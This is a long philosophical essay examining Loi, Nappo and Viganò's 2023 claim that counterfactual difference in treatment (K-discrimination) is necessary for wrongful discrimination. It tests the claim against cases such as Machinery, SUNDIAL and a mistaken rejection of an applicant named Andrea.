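# Loi, Nappo and Viganò on Discrimination and Counterfactual Fairness

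## The claim, and the two cases that introduce it

*How I Would have been Differently Treated* (2023), by Michele Loi, Francesco Nappo and Eleonora Viganò, is an article in moral philosophy about what discrimination is. The authors argue that someone has been wrongfully discriminated against only if belonging to another social group, such as the other sex or another race, would have changed how they were treated or their chance of being treated that way. The idea comes from machine learning, where researchers had proposed a similar condition as a test of whether an algorithm's predictions are fair.

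Loi, Nappo and Viganò, then at the Politecnico di Milano and the University of Zurich, published the article in *Res Publica*, a journal of moral, legal and social philosophy (volume 29, issue 2, pages 185–211). It came out online in March 2023, in a special issue on discrimination, fairness and the use of algorithms.

Most philosophers who write about discrimination ask what makes it wrong. Loi and colleagues suggest that they could start there because nobody doubts that the standard examples, such as apartheid in South Africa, are discrimination. People do doubt it in many cases involving software that predicts who will repay a loan or commit another crime, so the prior question of what makes something discrimination at all has become pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* also separates the two questions. It first defines discrimination simply as a disadvantage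 that falls on someone because of a trait they have. Philosophers disagree about each part of that definition, and the condition that Loi and colleagues defend is essentially a proposal about the words "because of".

### Counterfactual fairness

The condition derives from a definition that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). It presupposes a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations. Some of the variables are observable, such as a person's sex, height or exam marks. Others are background variables, which nobody observes and nothing in the model causes. Each observable variable has an equation that gives its value based on the variables that cause it. In a simple model, a person's height might equal the average for their sex plus an unobserved quantity that represents all the influences of genes and childhood diet that are unrelated to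 sex.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value. The features that depend on that variable, directly or through others, are its downstream features, and they may change as a result. Everything else stays the same. We can use such a model to work out what would have happened to a particular woman had she been a man. We infer the likely values of her background variables from her observed features, set sex to male, and then run the equations with those background values unchanged.

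Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with any features *x* in any group *a*,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

for every possible prediction *y* and every value *a′* that *A* can take. *A* is the protected attribute, a feature such as race or sex on which unfavourable treatment seems to need special justification; *a* is the person's actual group and *a′* some other group. *X* stands for the person's remaining observed features and *x* for their actual values. *U* is the set of background variables. *Ŷ* is the prediction, and the subscript *a′* marks the prediction that results when an intervention sets *A* to *a′*. *P* is probability, and the upright bar means "given that". What follows the bar is the same on both sides, and it describes the actual person. So the left side is the chance of prediction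 *y* for her as she is, and the right side is the chance of the same prediction for her with her group changed and the consequences of that change worked through.

One of their examples is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to buy red cars. Members of a certain race tend to buy red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer who prices by colour alone will overcharge them, even though its data doesn't include race. Suppose redness equals α*A* + β*U*, where *A* is race, *U* is aggression, and α and β are fixed numbers. Changing *A* then changes redness and therefore the price, so the price does not satisfy the formula. The insurer can make the price fair by using race. If it fits its prices to colour and race together, the race term exactly cancels the part of redness that race produced, and the price depends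 on aggression alone.

Kusner and colleagues also tried the criterion on predictions of first-year grades, using survey records of 21,790 American law students. They fitted a causal model to the data and changed students' race or sex within it. Changing race shifted the predictions of a standard method and, to a smaller degree, those of a method that did not use race or sex as inputs. Changing sex made little difference to either. The counterfactually fair predictors were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of about 0.92 or 0.93, against 0.87 for the standard method.

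### K-discrimination

Critics, including the philosopher Clinton Castro, had found counterexamples to this criterion as a theory of fairness, and Loi and colleagues accept that it fails as one. They keep its counterfactual core and use it to define what they call K-discrimination (the K presumably stands for Kusner). An outcome of a causal process is an instance of K-discrimination if, in some nearby world, the individual belongs to a different socially salient group and does not get the same treatment with the same probability.

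Loi, Nappo and Viganò argue that K-discrimination is necessary but not sufficient for ultima facie discrimination that is at least pro tanto morally wrong. Something is prima facie discrimination if it looks like discrimination, and ultima facie discrimination if it still proves to be discrimination on reflection. An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong in one respect, though it may be justified once everything is considered. If it is not justified even then, it is wrong all things considered. They allow that some ultima facie discrimination is not wrong in any respect, and they make no claim about those cases. They hold that where discrimination is wrong, the counterfactual difference is part of the explanation of why, and that theories that appeal to harm or disrespect supply the rest.

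The definition applies first to a whole causal process, and a single decision is discriminatory only because a discriminatory process produced it. This covers software predictions and decisions shaped by unconscious bias, where nobody need intend to discriminate. It also raises an old difficulty for counterfactual tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires a woman because she is a woman, when a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for leaking trade secrets. She would have lost her job even if she had been a man, yet the firing looks like sex discrimination. Whether the case meets the definition's condition depends on what counts as the process. Her sex changed the outcome of the employer's own decision, so the case meets the condition if that decision is the whole process, but not if the process includes the rest of the firm, which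 would have fired her either way. Loi and colleagues could answer that a manager who never acted is not part of the process that generated the firing, but then someone has to say where processes begin and end.

Loi and colleagues require the groups to be socially salient, a notion they borrow from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it shapes social interactions across a wide range of contexts. Kusner and colleagues had taken the list of protected attributes as given, which would let an analyst define the groups to get a desired result. Loi and colleagues leave it to sociologists to determine which groups qualify in a given society, including whether black women form a group of their own or belong to two groups at once.

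In a nearby world, the individual belongs to a different group, but the causal structure and the social meanings of the groups are the same as in the actual world. Worlds without gender roles, or with entirely different ones, are too far away to count. This restriction is the most contested part of the proposal, since some critics doubt that race and sex can vary while the social facts around them stay fixed.

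A university in Nazi Germany refuses to appoint a Jewish professor. In some nearby worlds the professor is Roma, and the university still refuses. Loi and colleagues say this does not matter, because one nearby world with a different probability is enough, and in some other nearby worlds the professor belongs to a group the regime favoured. This follows from the formula, since counterfactual fairness requires equality for every alternative group *a′*, and a single unequal one violates it. The probability in the other world only has to be different, not better. Loi and colleagues can use such an undemanding test because they offer it as a necessary condition and leave the rest of the definition to others.

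### Aetastopia and Machinery

Two short cases introduce the condition. In Aetastopia, an imaginary country, only age influences whether a person released on parole will reoffend. Men and women there have different age distributions, so an algorithm that decides parole by age releases the two sexes at different rates. In Machinery, a company brings in new machines that only workers at least 1.75 m tall can operate, and many of the women who work there have to leave. Loi and colleagues judge that Machinery is discrimination against women. They judge that Aetastopia only looks like discrimination and is a case of mere disparate impact, a difference between groups in how often a rule produces a given outcome.

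To check the verdict on Aetastopia, suppose the algorithm releases everyone over 40 and nobody else, and 60% of the women but only 30% of the men who come up for parole are over 40. A man of 35 stays in prison. If he had been a woman, he would still have been 35, because sex has no influence on age in this country, so he would still have stayed in prison. Women get parole twice as often as men, but nobody's parole depends on their sex. Ricardo Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, makes the general point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups, and a predictor can be counterfactually fair without it if it uses features that the protected attribute does not influence. Loi and colleagues add that Aetastopia's system may still be unfair in other ways,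 for instance if it wrongly labels one sex dangerous more often than the other.

The verdict depends heavily on the stipulation, though. In a real prison system, sex might be the reason male and female inmates differ in age. If judges were reluctant to jail young women, the women in prison would be older on average, and a young man's sex would be part of the reason the parole algorithm was assessing him. An analyst who started the causal process at the parole hearing would find no K-discrimination, but one who started it at sentencing might.

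Machinery gets the opposite verdict because sex does influence height. If a woman's sex were switched to male and her height changed accordingly, her chance of keeping the job would go up considerably. Loi and colleagues therefore consider the company's decision pro tanto wrong, though it might be justified all things considered, for example if new safety rules required the machines and no others were available.

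The comparison must allow height to change, because Loi and colleagues hold fixed only the features that group membership does not affect. The editors' introduction to the special issue misdescribes the comparison as changing a woman's gender to male and keeping all her other features the same. That test would reverse the verdict on Machinery. A man of 1.66 m would lose his job just as a woman of 1.66 m does, so there would be no K-discrimination.

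We still have to decide what her height would be if she were a man. One option is to keep her relative position, so that she is as many standard deviations from the male average as she was from the female one. Suppose, with invented but roughly realistic figures, that women's heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.63 m and a standard deviation of 0.065 m, and men's follow one with a mean of 1.77 m and a standard deviation of 0.07 m. A woman of 1.66 m then becomes a man of about 1.80 m. He keeps the job, so she meets the condition. A woman of 1.58 m becomes a man of about 1.72 m, who loses the job as she did. She does not meet the condition, so if the thesis is right, she did not suffer wrongful discrimination. The line between the two cases falls at about 1.61 m. If the workforce is typical, about 40% of the women who lose their jobs are shorter than that.

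Alternatively, the comparison might ignore her actual height. It would then be between women and men who share only her upstream features, the ones that sex does not influence, and whose heights follow the two bell curves. About 3% of such women reach 1.75 m, compared with about 61% of such men. This difference is the same whether the woman who lost her job is 1.66 m or 1.58 m tall, so both women meet the condition.

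Kusner and colleagues' formula fits the comparison that keeps her relative position. It conditions on her actual features, including her height, which is evidence about her background variables, and it holds those variables fixed in the other world. They stress that the definition compares one individual under two conditions, not two different individuals. But the formula yields an exact counterpart height only if we also assume that a single background quantity fixes both her height as a woman and the height she would have had as a man. Silva uses a bell-curve example to show that two such values could instead be correlated to any degree, and that no experiment can reveal the degree, since nobody is ever observed under both conditions. His example, applied to the invented heights, gives the following chances of keeping the job as a man.

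| Correlation between height as a woman and height as a man | Woman of 1.66 m | Woman of 1.58 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (keeps her relative position exactly) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 45% |
| 0 (height redrawn) | 61% | 61% |

At her actual height, the shorter woman has no chance of keeping the job. Unless the correlation is perfect, her probability of keeping it would be different if she were a man, so she meets the condition after all. Excluding her requires assuming that the correlation is perfect. That assumption can't be tested and is rather unlikely to hold exactly for a trait as complicated as height.

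The wording of the article fits the redrawn heights better. Loi and colleagues want to avoid the metaphysical question of whether someone could have belonged to another race and still been the same person. They imagine Frank, a Jewish job applicant, and say they are asking about the chances of people who share his features, apart from group membership and its effects, rather than how Frank himself would have fared had he not been Jewish. In discussing Machinery, they also speak of men "in place of the affected women". But the first-person title and their description of switching an individual's sex suggest the opposite. The two comparisons coincide if the men share every unobserved cause of the woman's height other than sex, because they then have her relative position too. However, the example Loi and colleagues give of a relevant similarity, "similar competences for a position", suggests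 a much coarser match.

The coarse comparison also has a problem. Kusner and colleagues considered a fairness test that only equates a group's average chances, and rejected it because strong discrimination against half the individuals could be offset by strong favour towards the other half. Suppose an employer hires women taller than the average woman and men shorter than the average man. Each sex has a 50% chance, so with redrawn heights there is no K-discrimination. Yet the employer looks at every applicant's sex, and any applicant who kept the same relative position would have got the opposite decision as a member of the other sex. If this is wrongful discrimination, as it seems to be, then on the coarse comparison wrongful discrimination can occur without K-discrimination. Keeping relative positions handles this employer correctly but misses the case of the woman who is 1.58 m tall.

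Under the coarse comparison, people who are not obviously victims also meet the condition. The condition requires only that the probability differ, so a man of 1.70 m who loses his job in Machinery meets it: his chance of keeping the job was 61%, and as a woman it would have been 3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a nearly identical case, a policy of firing everyone under 5′10″, and leaves it unclear whether a short man fired under it suffers indirect discrimination. The men who keep their jobs also meet the condition. This is true even if each person's height relative to others of the same sex is held fixed, since a man of 1.80 m would then have been a woman of about 1.66 m and would have lost the job.

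Loi and colleagues claim only that their condition is necessary for discrimination, so none of this counts against them, though it would refute a definition. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine at the University of Zurich announced the article, in *New publication by Eleonora Viganò on Res Publica*, with the words "if and only if", which make the condition sufficient as well. That version implies that the company in Machinery discriminates against the men it keeps.

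## Four cases used against counterfactual fairness

In *Just Machines* (2022), Castro uses a series of short cases to argue that a fair decision can violate counterfactual fairness and an unfair one can satisfy it. Castro argues that the criterion checks only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule, and so misses cases where the rule itself is unjust. Suppose a tool predicts which defendants the police will arrest again, in a town where uneven policing produces far more arrests of black people. Castro says using the tool is unfair, even if it applies its rule impartially. Castro still defends a counterfactual approach to fair machine learning in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), drawing on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness.

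Since Loi and colleagues concede the point about fairness, they have to show that the counterexamples do not carry over to K-discrimination.

### The Spanish test

Castro imagines a company that tests internship applicants on their Spanish. The job really requires Spanish, everyone had the opportunity to study it, and applicants pass if and only if they are fluent. One applicant, whom Loi and colleagues call Simon, is not Hispanic, never studied Spanish and fails. Had he been Hispanic, he would have passed without studying. The test therefore violates counterfactual fairness, even though it seems perfectly fair.

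To turn this into an objection to K-discrimination, a critic needs two premises, which Loi and colleagues grant for the sake of argument. Premise A is that a fair decision is not discrimination, and premise B is that a decision that violates counterfactual fairness is K-discrimination. The test is fair, so by A it is not discrimination, but it violates counterfactual fairness, so by B it is K-discrimination. This does not refute their thesis that all wrongful discrimination is K-discrimination, because only a case of wrongful discrimination without K-discrimination could do that. It would refute the converse claim, that all K-discrimination is discrimination.

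The logic is sound, though the case would refute the "if and only if" version that the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine announced. The Spanish test also has the same causal structure as Machinery, Loi and colleagues' case of a company whose new machines only tall workers can operate. In both, group membership influences a feature that the job requires. Loi and colleagues call Machinery pro tanto wrongful discrimination but see nothing unfair in the Spanish test, so they need something other than their condition to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that Simon could have learned Spanish, whereas people can't learn to be taller. But Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, describes a transport department that decides who gets a driving licence by predicting accidents from driving ability. A severe visual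 impairment reduces that ability and can't be cured by study, yet it seems fair to take the ability into account.

### Law School Success

Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Egalitarian Machine Learning* (2023), argue instead that a rule can satisfy counterfactual fairness and still be unfair. In their example, a law school's admissions team knows that race affects grades and test scores, so to be counterfactually fair it selects applicants who have passed a pre-law course. The applicants come from two perfectly integrated colleges, only one of which happened to offer the course. Race and sex make no difference to who gets in, so the rule satisfies counterfactual fairness. But the students at the other college had no chance to qualify, which violates substantive equality of opportunity, the principle that everyone should have sufficient opportunity to develop the qualifications for a position.

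Here too the critic needs two premises. Premise A\* is that every unfair decision is discrimination, and premise B\* is that a decision that satisfies counterfactual fairness is not K-discrimination. The admissions rule is unfair but satisfies counterfactual fairness, so the two premises together imply that it is discrimination but not K-discrimination, which the thesis rules out. Loi and colleagues reject A\*. The students at the other college may have a complaint about unequal opportunity, but any such inequality was not due to their race or sex.

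A critic might reply that Castro uses "fair" to mean, roughly, not wrongfully biased against members of protected classes. A\* is then close to true by definition, but the Law School Success admissions rule is fair, because it disadvantages no protected class. On a broader meaning of "fair", the rule is unfair but A\* is false, so the objection fails on either meaning.

The reply relies on Loi and colleagues' reading of "perfectly integrated", which is that group membership does not affect anyone's probability of attending either college. Equal proportions of each group at both colleges would not guarantee this. An earlier version of the case, in Castro, O'Brien and Schwan's *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, does guarantee it, because students are randomly assigned to two high schools. We also have to assume that race has no effect on who passes the course, which is a little strange in a story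 where race affects grades. If race does affect who passes, the rule is K-discrimination and the case no longer tests the thesis.

### SUNDIAL

Loi and colleagues agree that the system in their third case plausibly discriminates, so they cannot simply reply that not all unfairness is discrimination. The system, SUNDIAL, is an imaginary algorithm that helps decide whom to release before trial (in Loi and colleagues' version, whom to release on parole). It rates defendants as high risk if they both know the law and are mischievous, and race influences neither trait. But because of policing practices, such as placing police in some schools and not others, no white person who knows the law ever comes before SUNDIAL. As a result, it rates innocent black people as high risk more often than innocent white people. Castro argues that SUNDIAL is counterfactually fair but its use is unfair.

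Loi and colleagues reply that the case is under-described, and they distinguish two versions of it. In the first, racist policing explains why only black people with law knowledge face SUNDIAL. Race then affects the risk ratings, so there is K-discrimination and possibly wrongful discrimination. In the second, the pattern is an accident, so there is no K-discrimination, and they think it plausible that there is no wrongful discrimination either.

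Some invented figures show how much this depends on where the process begins. Suppose the police arrest one in five of the innocent but mischievous people in a town, but never white people who know the law.

| Innocent, mischievous people | In the town | Arrested and scored | Rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with law knowledge | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Black, without law knowledge | 50 | 10 | 0 |
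| White, with law knowledge | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| White, without law knowledge | 50 | 10 | 0 |

SUNDIAL wrongly rates 2 of the 12 black defendants as high risk and none of the 10 white ones. If the process begins when SUNDIAL scores those two defendants, their race makes no difference, since a white defendant with the same two features would certainly get the same rating. If the process begins with the policing, a black person with both features has a 20% chance of ending up with a high-risk rating, and a white person has no chance. So even the racist version is K-discrimination only if the policing is part of the process.

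Loi and colleagues say that no adequate description of the process can ignore it. Castro's causal diagram ignores it, since the diagram contains only knowledge, mischievousness and risk. Silva offers some support for the wider view, regarding selection bias as an extremely important part of modelling. Selection bias arises when an earlier process determines who gets into the data. Silva also says that counterfactual fairness inherits all the demands of a proper account of causality. If the wider view is right, SUNDIAL looks counterfactually fair only because the diagram is too small, and premise B\* is safe only when both conditions use the same causal model.

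The accidental version needs more care than it first seems to. If each arrest is a separate piece of luck, white people with law knowledge also faced a 20% risk, and all ten happened to escape. The probability of that is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%. Race made no difference, so there is no K-discrimination. (With a hundred such people, the probability would be about one in five billion, and nobody should believe that it was luck.)

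But luck can also affect whole schools. Suppose the town's schools are segregated, the police draw lots to decide which one to patrol, and they draw the black school. Had the defendant been white, she would have gone to the other school, where there were no police. Counterfactual fairness holds background variables fixed, and the result of the draw is one of them, so this version is K-discrimination too. Loi and colleagues can avoid this result only by using the probabilities from before the draw, when each school was equally likely to be chosen. That would at least be consistent with redrawing a worker's height in Machinery.

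Castro adds that the officials could have adopted a different system, RADAR, which ignores law knowledge and does not disadvantage black defendants in this way. Sophia Moreau, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees indirect discrimination as a kind of negligence, a failure to treat the disadvantaged group's interests as equally important. On that view, officials who knew RADAR avoided this disadvantage and kept SUNDIAL anyway might be discriminating, even if the original pattern was an accident. Loi and colleagues could ask what the officials would have done if the errors had fallen on white defendants. If they would have switched to RADAR, race affects their decision and the condition is met. If they would have kept SUNDIAL, they are careless about everybody, which is less obviously discrimination.

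### A screen without applicants

Loi and colleagues also discuss a system that is designed to reject immigrant workers but receives no applications. There is no K-discrimination because there is no outcome, although the system may seem discriminatory. They reply that the causal process never starts without applicants, so only the setup for a discriminatory process exists.

This is reasonable if the question is whether anyone has suffered discrimination. But the Stanford Encyclopedia says that policies and rules, as well as actions, can be discriminatory. Loi and colleagues could accommodate this by calling a policy discriminatory if applying it would produce discrimination, even if no one has applied it yet.

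They then change the example so that one worker, who is not an immigrant, applies and gets a job. The system would have rejected the application if this worker had been an immigrant. They conclude that the system now produces discrimination. But the only person it has dealt with is someone it accepted, and the conclusion does not follow from their condition. To get from K-discrimination to discrimination, they would need the inference they rejected in Simon's case.

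A better question is why no immigrants applied. If some did not apply because they had heard about the screen, the process arguably includes that decision. Each of them would have had a better chance of a job as a non-immigrant, so they meet the condition even though they never applied.

### How much the condition excludes

Simon and a great many other people meet the condition without suffering discrimination. The comparison lets every downstream feature change, so a selection rule meets the condition whenever it uses a feature that membership of some socially salient group influences. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) proposes a similar comparison for discrimination testing, between a complainant and the person they would have been if the protected attribute had not affected their other attributes. The two may differ in every attribute.

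Exam results, work experience, credit history and accent are all features of this kind. Socially salient groups by definition shape social interactions across many contexts, so it is hard to think of a trait that employers or universities select for and that no such group influences. The condition does exclude Aetastopia, Law School Success and the accidental version of SUNDIAL, all imaginary cases built so that group membership makes no difference.

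According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson makes a related complaint. If any causal explanation that runs through a trait is enough for discrimination, then a state discriminates when it fails to increase funding for middle schools, since this leaves marginalised pupils with fewer opportunities. This does not refute a condition that is merely necessary for discrimination, which can be true even if it excludes little. But Loi and colleagues also want their condition to limit which claims of discrimination are justified, and it will rule out few claims if nearly every real selection procedure meets it.

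The computer scientist Silvia Chiappa proposed a narrower criterion, path-specific counterfactual fairness, which counts only some of the causal paths from group membership to the decision. Simon's ethnicity affects his result through fluency, which is a fair path. If the examiners also gave higher marks to people they took to be Hispanic, that path would be unfair. To check for it, we ask whether Simon, with the same lack of Spanish, would have passed if the examiners had thought he was Hispanic. If the examiners are honest, he would not have passed, and the test is fair.

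If K-discrimination counted only unfair paths, it would exclude much more, but someone would have to decide which paths are unfair. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that path-specific methods depend on this decision and assume a known causal graph. In Machinery, the verdict would depend on whether the path from sex through height to the job is fair, which is a moral question. Loi and colleagues want a condition that is relatively independent of moral theory, so they have a good reason to count every path, even though their condition then excludes little.

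Beigang tries to separate fair from unfair predictions by comparing the sizes of effects. A protected attribute may affect a prediction no more than it affects the outcome being predicted. If a visual impairment raises someone's probability of an accident by 30 percentage points, a prediction that goes up by 30 points is fair and one that goes up by 45 is not. The Spanish test passes, because ethnicity affects the scores only as much as it affects fluency. Machinery seems to pass as well, because sex affects who keeps the job only as much as it affects who can operate the machines. But Castro's rearrest tool could pass too, since uneven policing makes race affect rearrest itself. The criterion doesn't account for how an effect comes about, which matters to whether a prediction is fair.

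### A rejection with two sufficient reasons

Although many people meet this condition, it may exclude some victims of wrongful discrimination. Suppose a haulage firm rejects all women and everyone without a lorry licence. A woman without a licence applies, and the firm rejects her on both grounds. Sex has no influence on who holds a licence, so if she had been a man, she would still have had no licence and the firm would still have rejected her. There is therefore no K-discrimination, and the thesis implies that she did not suffer wrongful discrimination, even though the firm barred her for her sex. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because each reason was enough by itself. Loi and colleagues could reply that the second reason lay outside the process in the case of the woman who leaked trade secrets, but they cannot say so here, because both rules belong to the same selection procedure.

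Loi and colleagues could question the details of the case. If driving schools discourage women, she would have been more likely to hold a licence as a man, so she meets their condition. She also meets it if the firm sometimes overlooks a missing licence. If it hires one unlicensed man in twenty, her chance of getting the job would have been 5% as a man, and it was zero as a woman. Most real cases probably contain some difference like this. But Loi and colleagues claim that their condition is conceptually necessary, so a single coherent case without such a difference is enough to refute that claim.

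They could also split the procedure into stages. If the firm rejects women's applications before it checks licences, the first stage is a process in its own right, and a man would have passed it. This works well when the stages are separate. But if one official notices the applicant's sex and her missing licence at once, we need another way to distinguish the two grounds for rejection, and the counterfactual no longer identifies the discrimination.

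Alternatively, they could imagine that she had a licence and then vary her sex. The firm would reject a licensed woman and consider a licensed man, so her sex makes a difference again. But this revised test seems to count too many cases as discrimination. Suppose a clerk discards her application because she has no licence, and the manager who rejects women never sees it. The revised test would still count her as discriminated against, although the ban on women played no part in her rejection.

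Finally, they could accept the verdict and say that the firm wronged her in some other way. They say something similar about an employer who rejects a man after mistaking him for a woman, calling this a "failed attempt to discriminate". That is harder to say here, since the firm made no mistake about her sex and its ban did apply to her.

Jonker (2019), in *Discrimination at a Distance*, describes a case from an American lawsuit that raises a similar problem. A white basketball coach loses his job because his white employer objects to his marriage to a black woman. This is clearly racial discrimination, but changing the coach's race may make no difference, because an employer with those attitudes might well have mistreated him even if he had been black. Loi and colleagues could apply their condition to his wife instead, since he would have kept his job if she had been white. Jonker does think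 that the employer's hostility is directed at her, and at black people in general, while the harm falls on the coach. But if only she meets the condition, it follows that the coach did not suffer wrongful discrimination.

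## A mistaken rejection and a fair lottery

The basketball coach lost his job because of his wife's race. Loi and colleagues rely heavily on another case, in which an employer rejects a man because of the mistaken belief that he is a woman. They use this case to argue against Lippert-Rasmussen's theory of discrimination, and a fair lottery to argue against the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's. Both theories are prominent, and neither implies that all wrongful discrimination is K-discrimination. Loi and colleagues conclude that any theory without this implication faces important objections.

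### Lippert-Rasmussen's definition

Lippert-Rasmussen compares how someone treats two people. Call the discriminator X, the alleged victim Y and the other person Z. In the version that Loi and colleagues quote, X discriminates against Y if and only if five things are true:

1. Y has some property that Z lacks, or X believes so.
2. X treats Y worse than Z.
3. X does this because of that property or that belief.
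4. The property is membership of a socially salient group.
5. Acts of this kind are common and make the group worse off, or they would do so if they were common, or X acts out of animosity towards the group or a belief that its members are inferior or should not mix with others.

The third clause has its own definition, which can be met in two ways. X's belief that Y belongs to the group may be a direct reason for the treatment. Or Y's actual membership may explain the treatment without X thinking about it, as long as this happens because people often treat the group worse for the first kind of reason. A hiring program that has learned from the decisions of sexist managers could fit the second description.

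The argument depends on the definition's wording about belief. If X acts on the belief that Y belongs to a group, the definition doesn't require that belief to be true.

### Two applicants called Andrea

Hans, a sexist German employer, is hiring a software developer. He screens CVs that have no photographs and do not state the applicant's sex. He rejects Andrea, an Italian man who is as well qualified as the people he selects. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy but a woman's name in Germany, so Hans thinks he is rejecting a woman.

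On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, Hans discriminates against Andrea. Loi and colleagues disagree, because Hans would also have rejected Andrea if Andrea had been a woman. Andrea's sex made no difference, so there is no K-discrimination. They accept that Hans harmed Andrea by denying him the job, and arguably wronged him by deciding on arbitrary grounds. But they regard the rejection as a failed attempt to discriminate, and they don't think it is on a par with the wrong Hans does to a woman he rejects for her sex.

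Andrea's complaint goes beyond arbitrariness. An employer who rejects everyone whose name begins with A is also arbitrary, but Andrea can add that Hans treated him as sexists treat women. Hans's attempt to discriminate also didn't fail in the most obvious sense, since his prejudice cost somebody a job. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, describes an employer who favours certain schools and hobbies to avoid hiring women. His ideas about which ones go with which sex are badly out of date, so the policy does not disadvantage women at all. Thomsen finds direct discrimination even in this case, in the choice of the policy.

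Andrea's case could meet the condition if we defined a group for him, such as people whom others occasionally mistake for women because of their names. He would have got the job if he had not belonged to that group. Loi and colleagues deny that the group is socially salient, because a few unrelated accidents do not shape someone's social life across many contexts. They add that people who are generally misgendered suffer a different kind of wrong.

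This is a fair reading of "socially salient", but it makes the verdict on Hans depend on how other people treat Andrea. Suppose Andrea moves to Munich, where landlords, banks and other employers keep assuming from his paperwork that he is a woman. At some point the mistake would affect enough of his life to put him in a salient group. Hans's rejection would then meet the condition, even though Hans would have done the same thing as before.

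The opposite problem arises when Hans also rejects a German woman called Andrea. He would have rejected a man with the same name, so her sex may seem to have made no difference either. This comparison holds her other attributes fixed, and *Uncovering Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) describes it as the standard one in discrimination testing. Loi and colleagues instead let her name change with her sex, because common names in the nearby worlds still indicate whether someone is a man or a woman. As a man, she would probably have had a name like Markus and a better chance of getting the job.

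The Italian Andrea's name should change as well. Loi and colleagues say that as a woman he would have had "the same observed traits", but an Italian woman would more likely be called Giulia. Hans would have rejected Giulia, but the verdict is safe only if he would have known that every name she might have had was a woman's. If he would have taken one in fifty of those names for a man's, Andrea would have had up to a 2% chance of the job as a woman. As a man called Andrea he had no chance, so he would meet the condition.

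The coarse comparison, which ignored a worker's actual height in Machinery, is worse for Loi and colleagues. If we ignore Andrea's actual name, we compare Italian men with Italian women. Hans would recognise most of the men as men, so their chances are much better than the women's. Andrea then meets the condition because of his sex, even though being a man was an advantage. To get the verdict they want, Loi and colleagues have to take his actual name into account.

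### What Hans believed

Some researchers think we should vary what the decision maker perceives. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, recommend studying perceived rather than actual traits when estimating the effects of race and sex. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the cause begins to act when the decision maker first perceives the trait. In Hans's case, we leave Andrea's CV as it is and change only Hans's belief about Andrea's sex. Andrea then has a chance of the job, and so does the German woman, without our having to work out what her parents would have named a son.

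But the perception test can't replace the original one. In Machinery, the company need not perceive anybody's sex, because the machines exclude short people. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, similarly points out that when a candidate lacks qualifications because of earlier discrimination, the present employer's perception of the candidate's race does not explain that lack. It can also be hard to change one perception alone. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that perceptions of race and of other relevant features are often linked. Hans might read a gap in a CV differently once he has decided that the applicant is a woman.

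We could combine the two tests. Someone would then suffer wrongful discrimination only if they would have had different treatment, or a different chance of it, had they belonged to another group or had the decision maker thought they did. This condition is still counterfactual, and it covers Machinery and both Andreas. Loi and colleagues could adopt it without changing much else in their theory, but they would have to give up their objection to Lippert-Rasmussen, since the two accounts would no longer differ on the Italian Andrea.

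German law supports Lippert-Rasmussen's view. The *General Act on Equal Treatment* (2006), published in English on the federal site Gesetze im Internet, protects job applicants as well as employees. Its ban on discrimination also applies when the discriminator "only assumes" that the victim has a protected characteristic. Lawmakers might want such a rule for practical reasons, since without it an employer who rejected an applicant he took to be gay could defend himself by disputing the applicant's sexuality in court. Still, Loi and colleagues stress the connection between discrimination and legal responsibility, so the legal usage is some evidence against them.

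The act is also relevant to the haulage firm that rejects a woman both because of her sex and because she has no lorry licence. It limits compensation to three months' salary for rejected applicants who would not have got the job even without the unequal treatment. This limit makes sense only if people can suffer discrimination that does not change the result.

Weinberger is more sympathetic to Loi and colleagues. He describes a consistent view on which racial discrimination requires an accurate perception of race. On this view, an employer who rejects a white candidate after mistaking them for black has not racially discriminated, a consequence Weinberger calls potentially controversial. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Buyers rely on signs of authenticity, but they ultimately care about whether the painting is authentic. He also regards mistakes about race as aberrant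 cases that are not really at issue when researchers study discrimination or lawmakers design protections against it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, likewise find it unclear whether a mistaken perception can make an act wrongful racial discrimination. They think the victim's actual race affects how the act is wrong, and how wrong it is.

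These points don't establish what Loi and colleagues need. A model of how discrimination usually works can leave out rare mistakes, but a conceptually necessary condition must hold in those cases too. And even if Hans wrongs a woman more seriously than he wrongs Andrea, he may be discriminating against both.

### If Andrea had been German

Under the rule that one differing world is enough, we can also vary Andrea's nationality. If he had been German, he would probably have been called something like Andreas, and Hans would have recognised him as a man. So if Italians are a socially salient group in Germany, Andrea meets the condition. This result reflects a real pattern. Simone and Nicola, like Andrea, are men's names in Italy, and an employer who guesses sex by German conventions will misjudge Italian men more often than German men.

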